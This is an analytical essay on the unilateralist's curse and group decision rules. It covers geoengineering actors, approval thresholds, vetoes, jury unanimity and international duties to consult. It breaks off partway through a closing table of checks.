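Four well-meaning actors deciding separately do worse than any one of them would do alone. Letting the tallest actor decide for everyone avoids this loss but uses only one of the four estimates. The threshold of 1 does better in both columns because an actor with unusually strong evidence can still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues write that in their five-actor case the tallest-decides rule nearly matches the threshold's payoff. Averaged over all initiatives with four actors, the rule achieves only about half of the threshold's improvement over deciding separately.

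Nobody will adopt this rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment. The paper's more practical suggestions are to follow existing laws and customs where these counteract the curse, to hold a majority vote (which does very well in the model), or to imagine how such a vote would go. As an example of a useful custom, it describes how, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them.

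The imagined vote is the most interesting of these suggestions because one person can do it in secret. An actor goes ahead only if it believes that most of the others who could do so would be in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so the rule will be imperfect, but it should restrain anyone who realises that their own view is unusually optimistic. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues extended the idea to secrets. The scientists with the airborne HIV can't ask the public whether to publish, but they can consider whether a public that knew everything they know would want the details released.

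### Doubts about the assumptions

The model simplifies by assuming that everybody wants the same thing. Even without that assumption, there still seems to be reason to think that lone actors go ahead more often than they should, because honest overestimates remain and any actors who gain privately from an initiative have an additional reason to approve it. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that no such reason remains. The remedies do work less well when goals differ, because they correct only for honest error, and deference can even help the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could destroy by pulling out. If the bosses all believed that they were serving the common good and conformed to one another's wishes, the cartel would last longer.

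The model also assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. In practice, one laboratory may have much better containment than another, and an actor that believes its rivals are more careless may hurry to act first.

An actor usually won't know N either, but one with only a vague idea of how many others there are can still do much better by being somewhat cautious than by ignoring them. Suppose there are four actors, but each thinks there are only two and so uses a threshold of 0.54 instead of 1. Their average payoff is 0.304, which is about three-quarters of the way from the naive result of 0.233 to the 0.327 they would get with the best available threshold.

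I'd worry more about independence.

Governments deciding whether to cool the planet would probably consult many of the same climate models, and scientists in one field have usually had similar training, so their errors may be correlated. Suppose that half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a source they all share, which gives any two errors a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one of twenty actors goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 would then be about 65 percent, compared with 96.8 percent if their errors were independent. Six independent actors would give about the same chance. At a correlation of 0.8, the twenty would be equivalent to about three independent actors. If all the errors were identical, they would be equivalent to one, and there would be no curse.

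Correlation between actors' errors offers less protection as the harm gets worse. For an initiative worth −2, twenty actors with a correlation of 0.5 are as dangerous as about nine independent ones. Correlation also weakens the benefit of pooling estimates more than it reduces the danger of deciding alone. If twenty independent actors averaged their estimates, they would approve an initiative worth −1 only about four times in a million. With a correlation of 0.5, they would approve it 8.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than two independent actors would. A group that relies on the same evidence may thus be as dangerous as six independent actors when its members decide alone, even though its pooled judgment is only about as good as that of two.

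Errors may also lean in one direction. If people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, even a single actor will approve too much, which is a separate problem from the curse. If they are too pessimistic, the curse can help. Suppose everybody underestimates initiatives by 1 on average, so an initiative worth +0.5 typically looks like −0.5. A single actor would go ahead with it 31 percent of the time, but at least one of five actors would 84 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but suspect it is rare.

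The 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues offers only historical anecdotes about how people really behave in unilateralist situations, and it reports no experiment in which volunteers faced such a decision. Its figures therefore show how often naive actors would go wrong, but don't measure how naive real people are. Some people presumably already hesitate when they notice that nobody else has gone ahead.

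### How many actors could cool the planet?

The hypothetical geoengineering case has twenty nations capable of acting alone. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) supposes that most cities could afford to put sulphates in the stratosphere. With so many capable actors, at least one would almost certainly do it in the model.

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) tried to count the actors properly. They considered a programme that would make the world 1°C cooler by mid-century than it would otherwise be. They don't think such rapid cooling is sensible, but chose it as an extreme version of what some influential commentators have in mind. The programme would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Major economies could easily afford that, and the largest corporations and richest individuals potentially could too.

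The difficulty is that no suitable aircraft exists. The programme would have to deliver one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year to the lower stratosphere, over the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. That would take between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft able to carry heavy loads at great heights. Only a few companies could build them, and these companies depend so heavily on their home governments, as customers and in other ways, that Horton and colleagues don't expect them to start without at least tacit official support. This leaves about ten states: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The need for airbases narrows the list only slightly, since states without suitable bases could probably obtain them.

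Horton and colleagues then ask which states could continue if others strongly objected, and they name only the United States and China. This assumes that the two superpowers can overcome or block everybody else. The gap in power is wide. In 2023 the United States spent about $916 billion on defence, China $269 billion and Russia, in third place, $109 billion. But Horton and colleagues have to assume that the gap will last until mid-century, and they call their conclusions provisional. They also say that nobody can know in the abstract whether either superpower could stop the other. Nielsen (2025), in another study of Chinese and American options, also describes the two countries as powerful enough to deploy on a large scale by themselves.

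If twenty naive and independent judges could each launch an initiative worth −1, it would go ahead 96.8 percent of the time. The chance is 82.2 percent with ten judges and 29.2 percent with two. Whether to count ten judges or two depends on how strongly the rest of the world would resist. If opposition were strong, eight of the ten would drop out, but if others only complained, all ten might stay in.

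The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. CFG, a European think tank, doubts that an individual could do it because a sustained programme needs several airbases, a sizeable fleet and at least tacit government approval, a reason similar to the one Horton and colleagues give. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) argue that civilians in other countries could detect a covert programme well before it was large enough to affect their climate. In a guide to solar geoengineering, SRM360 expects that even countries powerful enough to act alone would face constraints that weaken their incentive to do so.

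Many more actors, including countries, companies and even individuals, could carry out a smaller release today. SRM360 estimates that it would cost around $30 million to buy a business jet, modify it and release about five tonnes of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. That is about a millionth of the amount needed for substantial cooling and would have no meaningful effect on the climate, but it might force geoengineering onto the international agenda, which could be the aim. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) explores a possible route to larger-scale cooling, in which non-state actors release many small high-altitude balloons. This would be a different problem from the one in the model, though, because no single participant could cool the planet alone.

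The number of actors able to carry out geoengineering alone, N, depends on the project. It is probably between two and ten for rapid global cooling, and very large for a stunt.

### The case for mavericks

The main objection to the principle of conformity is that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, history seems to provide evidence against it. In their working paper, they considered whether Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, and called the implication embarrassing for their argument.

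*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds this concession into a general case against the principle. People already have many reasons not to act alone. They like to agree with those around them, they are loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk anything from a missed promotion to execution. Above all, finding a better way of doing things is hard. The post therefore calls an undiscriminating principle of conformity "one more source of drag on progress across the board". It grants that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but argues that people widely understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of them.

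The model shows how this could be right. When the four actors decide separately, 34 percentage points more of the initiatives worth −1 go ahead than when the tallest actor decides for everyone, but so do 16 points more of those worth +1. Separate decisions are therefore better if good initiatives are more than about 2.2 times as common as bad ones. I don't know the true ratio for new technology, but in ordinary science and business it could easily be above 2.2, and many bad ideas there also do little damage when they fail.

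The famous cases support the objection less than the general argument does. Besides Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, the post mentions Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. A doctor could try Semmelweis's handwashing on one ward and drop it if the patients did no better. Petrov is famous for not raising an alarm. If he fits the model at all, he is someone who could block a disastrous initiative, and people who favour shared approval want more opportunities to do that.

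Ellsberg is a harder case because he would presumably have lost an imagined vote among his colleagues. Adding outsiders to the vote, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, might have changed the result, but a leaker who can choose the voters can probably find some who agree with him, which makes the imagined vote a much weaker restraint. I think a commenter on the LessWrong post gives a better answer, pointing out that many of those who chose not to leak were implicated in what the papers revealed. They weren't impartial judges of the common good, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak would do harm.

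Bostrom and colleagues may be right that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones, but nobody in this debate has counted the forgotten failures. Their point mostly shows that a list of heroes or villains can't settle whether people who decide alone act too often.

If acting alone has done more good than harm, there are two possible explanations, which Bostrom and colleagues set out in 2013, and they have different lessons for the future. One is luck. If the benefits of many inventions depended on the same underlying fact, that science and innovation turned out well, then centuries of apparent successes might amount to a single foolish bet that happened to win. In that case, actors should adopt the principle now. The other explanation is that people used to be far too deferential, and the curse happened to push them in the right direction. The lesson then depends on whether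 they are still too deferential. If they are, removing only the curse could make decisions worse, because nothing would offset the excess deference.

The luck explanation seems weaker to me, because it would excuse almost any theory that history appeared to contradict. The second explanation makes the principle depend on the setting. Bostrom and colleagues think scientists may now have little or no bias towards conformity, because they win prizes for being original and first. That might be true when scientists decide what to publish, but it doesn't follow that people in a hospital or a government department have as little bias.

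Armstrong reaches a similar position for a different reason. He accepts the mathematics but argues that society doesn't need every individual to reason perfectly, because its institutions have adapted to past mistakes. In his example, a researcher using a computer to search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to discover such dangers. He thinks so even though many others are running similar searches, which might seem to make the curse a reason to drop the molecule. Markets similarly benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. He expects countries to settle geoengineering through long, tedious negotiations, which would force them to share information.

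The malaria researcher isn't really in a unilateralist situation, since passing on a molecule doesn't make it available to patients. Armstrong's point is roughly that many decisions that look unilateral are early steps in a process that somebody else can still stop, and that in those cases it is fine, even useful, for the most optimistic person to go first.

Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. A *tail risk* is a small chance of an extreme disaster. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to have learned from them. With so little data, people rely on their own theories and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse stronger. Armstrong's example is research that gives flu viruses new abilities. When critics challenged it, the researchers cited internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with closely aligned priorities. These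 reviews were designed for ordinary experiments, and such reviewers are also likely to share the researchers' errors.

Armstrong's example of an under-regulated area is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to catch pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care than someone whose mistakes a regulator would have caught. With new technologies, Armstrong worries more about large companies than small ones, because a large company can spread a harmful product so widely and quickly that it becomes too popular to ban. A government can more easily regulate away a small company's mistake. In 2016, Armstrong thought that future artificial intelligence, though not the AI of the time, would fall under all three exceptions.

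## How many parties should have to agree

In Armstrong's three exceptions, later institutions are unlikely to catch an optimist's mistake, so any check has to come before the initiative starts. The obvious check is to require other people's approval. Under a *k-of-N rule*, an initiative proceeds only if at least k of N designated parties approve. When k is 1, any party can go ahead alone, and when k equals N, any party can stop the initiative.

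### Five parties and one initiative

Suppose five parties judge an initiative that is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1. As before, their errors are standard normal and each approves if its estimate is positive, so each approves a bad initiative 15.9 percent of the time and a good one 84.1 percent. The table shows how often the initiative passes under each rule. In the last two columns, half of the variance in each party's error comes from a source that all five share.

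| Approvals required | Bad one passes (independent errors) | Good one passes (independent errors) | Bad one passes (half-shared errors) | Good one passes (half-shared errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 41.4% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% | 21.1% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% | 4.7% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | 1.5% | 58.6% |

If errors are independent, requiring three approvals instead of one prevents nearly all false approvals and blocks few good initiatives. Requiring more than three blocks many more good ones. Unanimity stops almost every bad initiative, but it also stops 57.8 percent of good ones, the same share of bad ones that go ahead when one approval is enough. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, unanimity is no better than letting any one party go ahead. Both rules are wrong 28.9 percent of the time on average, compared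 with 3.1 percent for a majority vote.

A group can also be more cautious without requiring more approvals. If it keeps the majority rule but asks each party to approve only when its estimate is above 0.5, a bad initiative passes 0.3 percent of the time and a good one 82.5 percent. Requiring four approvals produces almost the same figures, but the higher threshold gives the group's most nervous members no extra power.

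If all the parties make the same error, a bad initiative passes 15.9 percent of the time, no matter how many approvals the rule requires.

### When the harm is larger than the benefit

The two mistakes are rarely equally costly for the technologies at issue here. Let L be the harm that a bad initiative does and G the benefit of a good one. Let p be the chance that a party approves a bad initiative, and q = 1 − p the chance that it approves a good one. Raising the requirement from k − 1 approvals to k changes the outcome only when exactly k − 1 parties approve. With good and bad initiatives equally common, the stricter rule pays once

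L/G > (q/p)^(2k−2−N).

Each approval multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by q/p, which is about 5.3 here, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. When three parties approve and two refuse, the refusals cancel two of the approvals, leaving odds of 5.3 to 1 that the initiative is good. A group that requires four approvals would reject this initiative, which makes sense only if the harm from a bad initiative would be more than 5.3 times the benefit from a good one. When four approve and one refuses, three approvals remain after canceling, so the odds are 5.3 cubed, or about 149 to 1. Requiring a fifth approval then makes sense only if the harm would be more than about 149 times the benefit.

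A ratio of 149 is plausible for an engineered virus, where the harm might be a pandemic and the benefit slightly faster vaccine research. The thresholds also depend on how common bad initiatives are. They rise to about 48 and 1,340 if nine in ten initiatives are good, and fall to about 0.6 and 17 if nine in ten are bad.

These thresholds depend even more on whether the parties' errors are independent. When errors are half shared, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three above a ratio of about 1.8, and requiring five is better than requiring four above about 6. Shared errors make unanimity a much weaker guarantee, but they also make it worth requiring at a much lower ratio, because a vote of four to one is weaker evidence that the initiative is good. A group that doesn't know how much its members' evidence overlaps can't tell whether its threshold for requiring unanimity should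 be closer to 6 or to 149, the figure for independent errors.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The formula above is a special case of a condition that the economists Sah and Stiglitz derived while studying how organisations choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) contains their first comparison, between two extreme arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, each level passes on only the projects it approves, so a project needs everyone's approval. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member accepts it. An army's chain of command is close to a hierarchy, and a market in which an inventor needs only one willing investor is close to a polyarchy.

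The condition comes from *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), which adds committees with any value of k. A five-level hierarchy accepts exactly what a unanimous committee of five accepts, but it usually needs fewer evaluations because it stops at the first refusal. In the five-party example, the hierarchy would need an average of 1.2 evaluations for a bad initiative and 3.6 for a good one, while the committee always needs five. The disadvantage is that the hierarchy's evaluations happen one after another. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a note on the two extremes, concludes that either is usually suboptimal.

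Sah and Stiglitz also show that if members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the number of approvals required, k, should rise by about one for every two members added to a committee. A group should therefore require a certain *margin* of approvals over refusals, and the percentage matters much less. When the harm is 20 times the benefit, the best rule is four approvals for five parties (80 percent) and 12 for 21 parties (57 percent). Requiring 80 percent of the 21 would mean 17 approvals, and the seventeenth would be worth requiring only if the harm were more than 90 million times the benefit.

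Larger groups can also make both mistakes rare. A simple majority of 21 independent parties passes a bad initiative about one time in 8,500, nearly as rarely as unanimity among five, and passes 99.99 percent of good ones. The pair's earlier *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if each does better than chance, but that cost prevents this. A more serious obstacle for a dangerous new technology is that the world may not contain 21 judges who know the subject and haven't learned it from one another.

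All of this assumes that members report only yes or no, which Sah and Stiglitz justify on the grounds that it is hard for members to share everything they know. If the five parties could average their estimates instead, a bad initiative would pass 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent under a majority vote.

### When the parties want different things

The members of these committees share a goal and disagree only about the facts. In Weitzman's free-driver model, the nations disagree because they want different amounts of cooling, and none of them is mistaken.

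Five equally populous nations might ideally want 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 degree of cooling. Without any rule, the nation that wants the most cooling sets the level at 1 degree for everyone. In Weitzman's model, a nation loses λ for each degree above its ideal and 1 − λ for each degree below. At his suggested λ of 3/4, the five nations' losses total 2.25 with 1 degree of cooling, 0.5 with none, and 0.475 with 0.1 degrees, which is the lowest possible total.

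Weitzman proves that a voting rule can reach this best level without anyone calculating it. Any increase in cooling needs a share λ of the votes, here three quarters, and any decrease needs 1 − λ, or one quarter. If there is no cooling at first, four of the five nations would vote for 0.1 degrees, and 80 percent is enough. Cooling would then stay at 0.1 degrees, because only three nations would vote to raise it to 0.3 and only one would vote to return to zero. A simple majority rule, which is right when λ is 1/2, would settle on 0.3, the amount the middle nation wants.

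The same stakes can therefore call for different rules. If overdoing it is three times as bad as underdoing it, a committee of five honest but fallible judges needs only three approvals, because 3 is less than 5.3, while Weitzman's five nations need four. A refusal on the committee is evidence about a shared question, so enough approvals can outweigh it. In Weitzman's assembly, a refusal means that the nation would lose from the decision, and other nations' approvals don't reduce that loss. Requiring a fixed percentage of approvals therefore makes sense when interests conflict, but it is far too strict for honest error in a large group.

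Weitzman's theorem assumes that everyone in every nation has the same λ and that losses rise linearly. A country whose monsoon fails therefore loses no more per degree of unwanted cooling than one that would mildly prefer the old weather. Weitzman admits that he has no strong foundation for treating losses this way and does so because it gives a sharp result. This is probably the most damaging of his assumptions, since a vote weighted by population reflects how many people object but not how badly each would suffer.

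The proposal's one real advantage is that cooling the planet is almost free, so countries wouldn't first have to agree on who will bear the cost, as they do when negotiating emissions cuts. Weitzman therefore thinks a voting system might be "ever-so-slightly easier" to achieve. But he doesn't explain well why a country would join. The nation that wants the most cooling gives up the most by joining, and votes weighted by population offer little to some powerful states. The United States would have about 4 percent of the votes, though it is one of only two countries that Horton and colleagues think could continue cooling despite strong objections.

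### How unanimity can let more mistakes through

So far we have assumed that each party votes as it would if it were deciding alone. A sophisticated party might vote differently, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* with a model of a jury.

Each juror privately sees a sign of guilt or innocence, and they vote without talking. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, most of them have probably seen signs of guilt, and their evidence together outweighs one contrary sign. A juror who has seen a sign of innocence may therefore vote to convict. When everyone reasons like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, and the jury can convict more innocent people than it would under a majority rule. As the jury grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under every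 rule that requires a fixed share of the votes, except unanimity.

The same thing happens when the five parties vote on approving an initiative instead of convicting a defendant. Under unanimity, each should approve whenever its estimate is above about −1.14, instead of above zero. A bad initiative then passes 5.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent if every party keeps the threshold at zero and 3.1 percent under majority rule. Under majority rule, no party has a reason to move its threshold from zero, because its vote is decisive only when the other four have split evenly.

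Bostrom and colleagues, however, recommend the same reasoning to anyone who could spoil an initiative, just as they recommend a higher threshold to anyone who could launch one. Both they and Feddersen and Pesendorfer are right. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the adjustment cuts the average error rate from 28.9 percent under naive unanimity to 6.6 percent, because a good initiative now passes 92.2 percent of the time. But it hurts people who chose unanimity for its near-perfect protection against bad initiatives, because they lose that protection.

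Real approvers may not behave like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six volunteers on an equivalent problem. When the vote had to be unanimous, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed the other way, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions did not match the theory.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) also questions the set-up, by letting jurors talk to each other or end in a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting is then a stable strategy, and when jurors vote honestly, unanimous verdicts make fewer errors than any alternative. In the five-party example, suppose that all five must agree either way and that any split sends the question to a new panel. Honest voters then eventually approve a bad initiative 0.02 percent of the time and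 a good one 99.98 percent, after an average of 2.4 panels. A court can summon new jurors, but there is no second set of nuclear powers to consult when the existing ones disagree. The same parties could, however, return to the question after more research.

The jury result in its pure form probably doesn't apply to dangerous technology. It requires approvers who share a goal and don't discuss the decision, while governments and laboratories can usually talk and often want different things. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a lost benefit also has good reason to refuse, whatever the others think. But a weaker version seems plausible, in which an approver with doubts signs because four other careful parties must sign too. Discussion might help, though Feddersen says in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people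 have thought".

Unanimous approval can also be a warning sign. The working paper *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may be under someone's control. Controlled judges all vote the same way, so a unanimous vote may deserve less trust than one with some dissent. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant when all its judges voted to convict.

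Even a small chance of capture can produce this effect. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an initiative's backer has secretly won over all five parties, who then approve it whether it is good or bad. Five approvals would then make the odds only about 42 to 1 that the initiative is good, compared with about 4,200 to 1 if capture were impossible. Four approvals and one refusal would give higher odds, 149 to 1, because the refusal rules out capture.

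### The price of a veto

If the Security Council's five permanent members were all honest judges with the errors assumed here, at least one would veto a resolution worth +1 in 57.8 percent of cases. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse "with merely the sign reversed". They acknowledge that some actual vetoes presumably reflect national interests, and mention Russia and China blocking resolutions on the conflict in Syria. Learning that it is the most pessimistic of the five can lead an honest state to reconsider its veto, but it won't sway a state that vetoes out of self-interest.

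Self-interested veto holders can also charge for their approval. Suppose an initiative is worth 100 to its backer and would harm each of four other parties by 5, and all four must agree. The backer could compensate them with a total of 20 and still be 80 better off. But because no party is replaceable, each can hold out for more. If each demands 30, the total is 120, which is more than the initiative is worth to the backer, and it fails. If the backer needed only three of the four to agree, it could leave out whoever asked for the most, and competition would push the price down towards 5.

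This argument for abolishing vetoes is weaker than it seems, because the party that the backer leaves out still suffers the harm and gets no compensation. The backer also can't easily tell whether a party that demands 30 is bluffing or really expects to lose that much. A veto protects people with unusual and serious objections, but it also lets others pretend to have them.

Vetoes also take time, as does any rule that makes many parties talk. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each member needs an hour to explain what they know, n members need n hours when each addresses the whole group, but n(n − 1) hours when they talk in pairs. Five members would need 5 hours as a group or 20 in pairs, and twenty members would need 20 or 380.

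A delay of an hour or a month hardly matters for most decisions, but it can matter a great deal in an emergency such as Weitzman's scenario of a sudden methane release. Suppose cooling the planet would then be a good idea, but it loses 10 percent of its value each month and each review takes a month. A committee of five that reviews the plan together and decides by majority preserves 87 percent of the original value on average. A committee that must be unanimous preserves 38 percent. A five-level hierarchy preserves 25 percent, because its levels review the plan in turn and take five months to approve it.

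When a wrongful refusal is more dangerous than a wrongful approval, the formula for L and G recommends requiring fewer approvals. If a wrongful refusal does 20 times as much harm, two approvals out of five are best. But everyone who wants to hurry will claim to be in this situation. A group could reduce arguments about this by agreeing in advance what counts as an emergency and which rule applies in one.

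### Who should hold the votes

So far this section has taken the five parties as given. Choosing them may matter more than choosing k, and Bostrom and colleagues leave that choice open. They provisionally suggest a majority vote among those capable of undertaking the initiative. This is practical because outsiders can often identify that group fairly easily.

Supporters may be overrepresented in that group, sometimes by enough to reverse the result. If twenty governments each consider building aircraft to cool the planet, when doing so would be worth −1, on average about three will mistakenly judge it worthwhile. If only those three build the aircraft, a later vote among capable governments passes three to nothing, whereas a vote among all twenty would have failed three to seventeen. Bostrom and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason to include actors who could have acquired the means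 but chose not to.

The affected parties have the strongest moral claim to a vote. They are also the best choice of voters where interests conflict, because nobody else can report how an initiative would harm them. Weitzman's assembly, with votes in proportion to population, is an electorate of this kind. But many affected people can't judge technical risks, and adding uninformed voters makes factual mistakes more likely. Three of the parties in the example, deciding by majority, would pass a bad initiative 6.8 percent of the time. Adding two people who vote by tossing a coin doubles the figure to 13.6 percent.

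This suggests giving different groups different questions. By the reasoning behind Weitzman's weights, a group should go ahead only if the probability of harm is below 1 − λ. Technical experts are best placed to estimate that probability. The affected parties, or their representatives, have the better claim to set λ, which expresses how much worse they consider one mistake than the other. Weitzman would ideally have countries settle λ at a constitutional convention, well before geoengineering is a real threat, when they might not yet know which side of the argument they will be on. The two questions would never be fully separate, because experts who dislike an initiative can skew their estimates, but dividing them would at least show whether the parties disagreed about the probability of harm or about λ.

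Some actors want a vote but won't accept the result, like the nation that intends to cool the planet whatever the other four decide. Bostrom and colleagues see two reasons to exclude such a nation from the vote. Voters who agree to defer to the result give up some of their freedom to decide, and it seems unfair for a nation that gives up nothing to influence them. Exclusion might also encourage that nation to agree to defer.

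In the five-party example, excluding that nation from the vote doesn't change the outcome. If the nation favours the initiative, it goes ahead regardless of the vote. If it opposes the initiative, three of the other four have to approve, whether or not its refusal is counted. A bad initiative therefore goes ahead 17 percent of the time whether or not the nation is excluded, compared with 3.1 percent when all five obey a majority vote. Even if the other four required unanimity among themselves or renounced the initiative altogether, the figure would still be 15.9 percent.

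## When others have been adequately consulted

A nation that intends to cool the planet whatever the other four decide can still ask for their opinions, hold hearings and publish the replies. An observer can tell this from a consultation that matters by asking what the other parties can do if they object.

### Four degrees of involvement

*Notification* allows others only to prepare for the initiative or protest against it. *Consultation* also requires the actor to hear their objections while the decision can still change, although the actor may then go ahead anyway. *Consent* allows an affected party to stop the initiative, or at least keep it off its own territory. *Sign-off* allows a designated person or body to stop the initiative, whether or not it affects them.

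Sign-off can be a weak safeguard because the approving body may be able to refuse only on certain grounds. Reflect Orbital, a Californian company, plans to launch a satellite with a mirror about the size of a tennis court, which could light up a patch five kilometres wide after sunset. According to Head Topics' *Space mirror satellite Eärendil-1 faces growing backlash over safety and environmental concerns*, the plan drew more than 1,800 public comments, far more than a satellite application usually receives. Researchers warned that the beam could briefly blind pilots and ruin astronomical observations. The Federal Communications Commission approved the satellite after weighing the few matters the law lets it consider. No federal body has explicit authority to stop a satellite because it might endanger public health, safety or research, so the commission couldn't act on objections about those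 risks.

### What international law requires

Unless a treaty grants a veto, a state's duty to consult its neighbours ends once it has heard their objections and honestly weighed them. In the classic case, from the 1950s, France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees to a power station. The water normally flowed into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France promised to return the same volume to the river, but Spain argued that treaties between the two countries required its prior agreement.

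The arbitral tribunal in the 1957 Lake Lanoux case ruled that France had to inform Spain, negotiate in good faith and give Spanish interests reasonable weight, and that it had done so. France did not need Spain's permission, the tribunal reasoned, because requiring prior agreement would let one state paralyse another's use of its own territory. But the tribunal also thought a state could breach good faith by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

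The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, took a similar approach in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that might cause significant physical harm in another country, including those with only a low probability of disaster. The state where the activity would take place must assess the risk, notify any state likely to be harmed, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. If the two states talk and can't agree, the state planning the activity may still go ahead, provided it takes the other's interests into account. It may also withhold industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law.

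Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) requires a state to hold "appropriate international consultations" before an activity in space if it has reason to believe that the activity could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful exploration and use of space. The article sets no deadline and gives other states no right to veto the activity. It protects only activities in space, so it does not protect a pilot dazzled by a mirror in orbit, and lawyers could argue about whether it protects an astronomer on the ground.

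A duty to consult can have some force without a veto, mainly by making the actor wait. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina before giving the river's joint commission the information that a 1975 treaty required. In its *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken the treaty, which barred it from authorising or building the mills during the notification and negotiation period. But once that period ended without agreement, nothing in the treaty stopped Uruguay from building. The Court found no proof that the one mill in operation had caused the pollution Argentina alleged. It let the mill stay open and held that its finding of a procedural breach was a sufficient remedy.

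Argentina also complained about how Uruguay had consulted the people living near the mills. The Court thought that Uruguay had consulted them, but that none of the legal instruments Argentina relied on required it to. Governments owe most of these duties to each other, so a citizen whose government doesn't object may have no claim under them.

Some treaties require consent. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), a country must give *advance informed agreement* before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release there. The importing country has 270 days to approve the shipment, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline, and its silence doesn't count as agreement. However, this right covers only organisms that arrive as cargo. If one country releases mosquitoes carrying a gene drive and they fly into another, the protocol's rules on unintentional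 movements probably apply, which require only notification and consultation. Organisms that spread by themselves are more dangerous, yet the neighbouring country has less power over them.

Requiring states to consult but letting them proceed over objections is a reasonable compromise for a pulp mill, because a court can order its owner to close it. It is much less suitable for an irreversible release, because an objector's only remaining option is a legal claim after the harm is done.

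### Standards for a genuine consultation

English courts use four requirements to judge whether a public body has properly consulted people. The barrister Stephen Sedley proposed them in a 1985 case about Brent council's plans to close schools in London, and the judge accepted them. The council had to consult while its proposals were still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the replies into account. Lawyers call these the *Gunning principles*, after the claimant. A council may have a preferred plan when it consults, but it must still be willing to change it.

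The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014 in *Moseley*, a case about Haringey council's plan to cut tax support for poorer households after the central government reduced its funding. The consultation papers implied that there was no alternative, but the council could have raised council tax, spent its reserves or cut services, and had already rejected these options. The Court held that the consultation was unlawful because people could not respond sensibly without knowing this. It did not order a new consultation, which it thought would be disproportionate by then, so the decision stood even though the objectors had won on procedure, as in *Pulp Mills*.

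A stricter standard is *free, prior and informed consent*, which the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies to Indigenous peoples. This means they should decide without coercion, before the project receives approval, and with full information about what it involves. States may not store hazardous materials on Indigenous land without this consent, but for most other projects they need only consult "in order to obtain" it. Governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about whether a state may proceed if it consults them but does not obtain consent.

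Neither standard was written for an initiative that people can't keep off their own land. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, address this problem in their 2016 report *Gene Drives on the Horizon*. The report distinguishes the communities living near a release site, the stakeholders with a professional or personal interest in it, and the wider public, who share in democratic decisions but have no direct connection to the site. It recommends planning how to engage these groups from the start of the research, and suggests that the results of that engagement may matter as much as the science in deciding whether to release a gene-drive organism. This approach suits a technology that develops in stages, because people can object to the next stage while the current one is still small. It is less helpful if the people near the site want gene-drive mosquitoes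 released and the rest of the country doesn't.

### Checks for an outsider

These standards overlap enough to combine into a set of checks that someone outside the project could make, mostly from dated documents.

| Check | Evidence to inspect |
|---|---|
| Could any answer have changed the decision? | What the actor had already signed, bought or started; any reply it said beforehand would stop or alter the plan |
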